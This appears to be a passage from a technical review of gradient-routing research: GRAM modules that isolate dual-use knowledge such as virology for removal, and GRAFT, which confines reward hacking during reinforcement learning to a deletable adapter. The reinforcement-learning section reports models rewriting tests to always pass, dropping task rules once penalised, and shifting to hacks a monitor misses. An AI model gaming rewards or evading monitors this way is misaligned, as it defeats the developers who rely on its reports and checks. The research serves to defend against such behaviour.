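1. On a batch of general data, the core runs and all the core weights change, including attention and embeddings. With probability p_cr, one randomly chosen module also runs and changes, so that the core learns to work with modules on or off.
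2. On a batch of virology data, the core and the virology module run. The module always changes, but the core weights change only with probability p_as.
3. In both cases, the modules that do not run do not change.
4. After training, the developer keeps the core and the modules a user is allowed to have, and switches off the others.

Roland and colleagues report results as a *compute ratio*. They train an ordinary baseline model on all the data and fit a curve L(s) to its loss on each dataset after s training steps. The compute ratio of another model is

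L⁻¹(the model's loss) / L⁻¹(the baseline's final loss),

where L⁻¹ gives the step at which the baseline reached a given loss. If the baseline trained for 10,000 steps and had already matched the other model's virology loss at step 6,000, the ratio is 0.6. This is the same idea as the "equivalent share of training" reported for parameter decomposition. A ratio of 0.6 does not mean that the model can still do 60% of virology tasks, because loss does not fall evenly during training and need not track success on tasks.

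In small models trained on children's stories, raising p_as from 0 to 1 increased the ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 for capabilities whose modules were on. But it also increased the ratio from 0.69 to 0.89 for capabilities whose modules were off, because the core had learned more of those capabilities.

### Results on stories and on dual-use subjects

The main story experiment used Simple Stories, a dataset of two million artificial children's stories with 48 topic labels. Four topics, including alien encounters, had their own modules, and stories on the other 44 formed the core data. Every model had about 26 million parameters. The last column gives the ratio after fine-tuning on 128 text sequences from each removed topic.

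| Method | Core | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The filtered models never saw the removed topics but still scored 0.78 on them, since a model can learn most of what it needs to predict stories on those topics from other stories. The sensible target for GRAM is therefore 0.78 rather than zero, and GRAM met it. MaxEnt fine-tunes a finished model to make its predictions on unwanted data as uncertain as possible, and further fine-tuning almost completely reversed this effect. The LoRA method trains a model on core data and then adds a separate adapter for each topic. Its lower score on removed topics partly reflects a weaker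 core. DEMix did badly on everything because each expert had to learn basic language from its own small share of the data.

In one example, the GRAM model continued a story that opens with a boy hearing a strange whirring noise outside. It introduced a small glowing alien when the alien module was on and tiny robots when the module was off.

The more realistic test used models with 800 million parameters and 16 billion tokens of core data, drawn from web text, code and scientific papers. The four other subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialised codebase. Each had about 40 million tokens and its own module, a tenth as wide as the core MLP. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering on core, kept and removed subjects, and it used the training compute of one model instead of five. Fine-tuning again restored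 most of what MaxEnt had removed.

LoRA adapters did about as well as GRAM in this test, so the result does not show that routing during pretraining is necessary for this separation. When Roland and colleagues switched on all four capabilities at once, GRAM's performance held up even though no training batch with known labels had used that combination, while the LoRA model became worse in every category. Four modules that can be combined freely give 16 possible versions of the model.

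### Scaling from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, increasing the data with the model and keeping only the virology module on. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. For both methods, the compute ratio on the removed subjects fell as the models grew, while performance on core data and virology stayed high. The researchers suspect that small models improve on every subject mainly by learning general language, while larger models learn more subject-specific knowledge, which they can't get from the core data alone.

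Removed knowledge was also harder to restore by fine-tuning in larger models, but the test used less data relative to their original training. At every size, it used 512 passages per removed subject, or about half a million tokens. That is about 22% of the subject's original training data for the smallest model, 1.3% at 800 million parameters and 0.2% at 5 billion. Some of the improvement would therefore appear even if removal worked no better in larger models.

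The two largest sizes had only one run each, and GRAM's virology score at 5 billion parameters was unexpectedly high. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients from several small batches. They had been sampling the restricted subjects three or four times as often to compensate for a weakness in the old procedure, and they kept doing so after switching to the new one. In a check at 200 million parameters, the new procedure raised the score on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 but barely changed the score on removed subjects, at 0.70 and 0.69. The anomaly therefore affects the evidence about what GRAM keeps more than the evidence about what it removes.

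### Routing unintended behaviour in reinforcement learning

Gradient routing can also target behaviour that appears during reinforcement learning, where a model tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. Models often learn *reward hacking*, earning reward in ways the developer did not intend, such as rewriting a test so that it always passes. Penalising the hacks that a monitor detects can teach the model to use hacks that the monitor misses. Cloud and colleagues saw this in a small grid world, where an agent learned to avoid a forbidden square when the training process could identify the square, and to seek it out when the process could not.

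In October 2026, Ward, Hu and colleagues proposed an alternative called GRAFT in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They freeze a pretrained model and add two small adapters to every MLP block, one to keep and one to discard. Both adapters are on while the model attempts the task. If the monitor flags an attempt, only the discard adapter learns from it, at double strength. Otherwise both learn. The monitor does not change the reward on these attempts, so the model gets no extra reward for avoiding detection. Separate "anchor" batches train only the keep adapter. At the end of training, the developer deletes the discard adapter.

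In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into a target number and return both its solution and the code that tested it. The monitor could detect only tests rewritten to always pass. When penalized for these rewrites, the model stopped making them but removed the rule against reusing numbers in about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, the model rewrote tests in up to 38% of attempts before one of its two adapters was deleted. After the deletion, its total hacking rate was 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before training, and it solved about 16 percentage points more problems honestly. The routing itself mattered, since training both adapters on everything and then deleting one left a hacking rate of about 22%.

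The method also worked when Qwen3-32B was trained on recorded coding sessions. About half of the sessions contained hacks, and only a fifth of those were labelled. When Ward and colleagues explicitly asked the trained model to hack, it did so on none of 99 tasks, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Without that request, the models trained with most methods, including GRAFT without routing, hacked on fewer than 5% of tasks. Each method had only one training run.

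Experiments with a much smaller model exposed several failures:

- **Hacks of a different kind.** In an addition task, words such as "indeed" and "actually" earned extra reward. GRAFT worked when the monitor detected "indeed", but when Ward and colleagues swapped the detectable and undetectable words, the model still hacked about 60% of the time.
- **Nothing but hacks.** In one version of a sorting task, the model attempted the hack on every prompt, so it never produced honest solutions that training could strengthen.
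- **Missing anchor batches.** Without them, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of six environments.

GRAFT also often did worse than a penalty on the intended task, even where it reduced hacking more.

The frozen model could already rewrite a test, and sometimes did, so deleting the adapter is not evidence that the ability to hack was located there. The adapter held the increased tendency to rewrite tests, which the developer wanted to remove.

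### What the partition guarantees

GRAM's training rules determine which weights may change on which batches, but they don't guarantee that the core learns nothing about virology. In the 800-million-parameter runs, p_as was 0.5, so half of the virology batches also changed the core. In the two-weight example, that would leave a third of the skill in the core. In the actual experiments, the core did about as badly on removed subjects as a filtered model, but this could change with different data or settings.

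Even with p_as at 0, the core could learn a restricted skill from related material. General biology covers much of the knowledge needed to misuse virology, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when capabilities overlap this much. Data filtering has the same limit, so a core that matches a filtered model could still have the capability.

Wrong labels can also let the skill reach the core. Roland and colleagues addressed this with an experiment in which half of the data had no labels. On unlabelled batches, they ran and updated the core and every module. With all modules off, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA adapters, which had to treat unlabelled data as core data. GRAM's core score was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

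This is good evidence that gradient routing tolerates missing labels, but wrong labels are a separate problem. If a virology paper is mislabelled "general", GRAM treats it as core data and usually runs the core alone. With p_cr at 0.2 and four modules, the virology module would be on for only 5% of such batches, so it could rarely absorb the paper's content. Developers can reduce this risk by labelling data as safe only when they are confident that it is. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues left 90% of the non-biology data unlabelled.

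The missing labels in Roland's experiment were also spread over all the data, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text. GRAFT's monitors systematically missed some kinds of hacks, and the results depended on whether these resembled the hacks they detected. It is also unclear how much absorption contributes. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the designated weights, but Ward and colleagues did not see a strong separation of this kind in exploratory tests. They suggest that GRAFT may work partly because a model that already earns reward from detectable hacks has less to gain from trying others.

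The experiments test no recovery more directly than the other claims that make up exclusive location, but only up to half a million tokens per subject. Roland and colleagues expect a determined attacker with much more data or compute to recover part of the capability, as with a filtered model. Deleting a module also wouldn't stop someone from putting the missing information in the prompt, a weakness that Shilov and colleagues expect their method to share with filtering. All the GRAM results measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can carry out dangerous tasks. They also come from models straight after pretraining, and nobody yet knows whether later instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would strengthen or weaken the separation.
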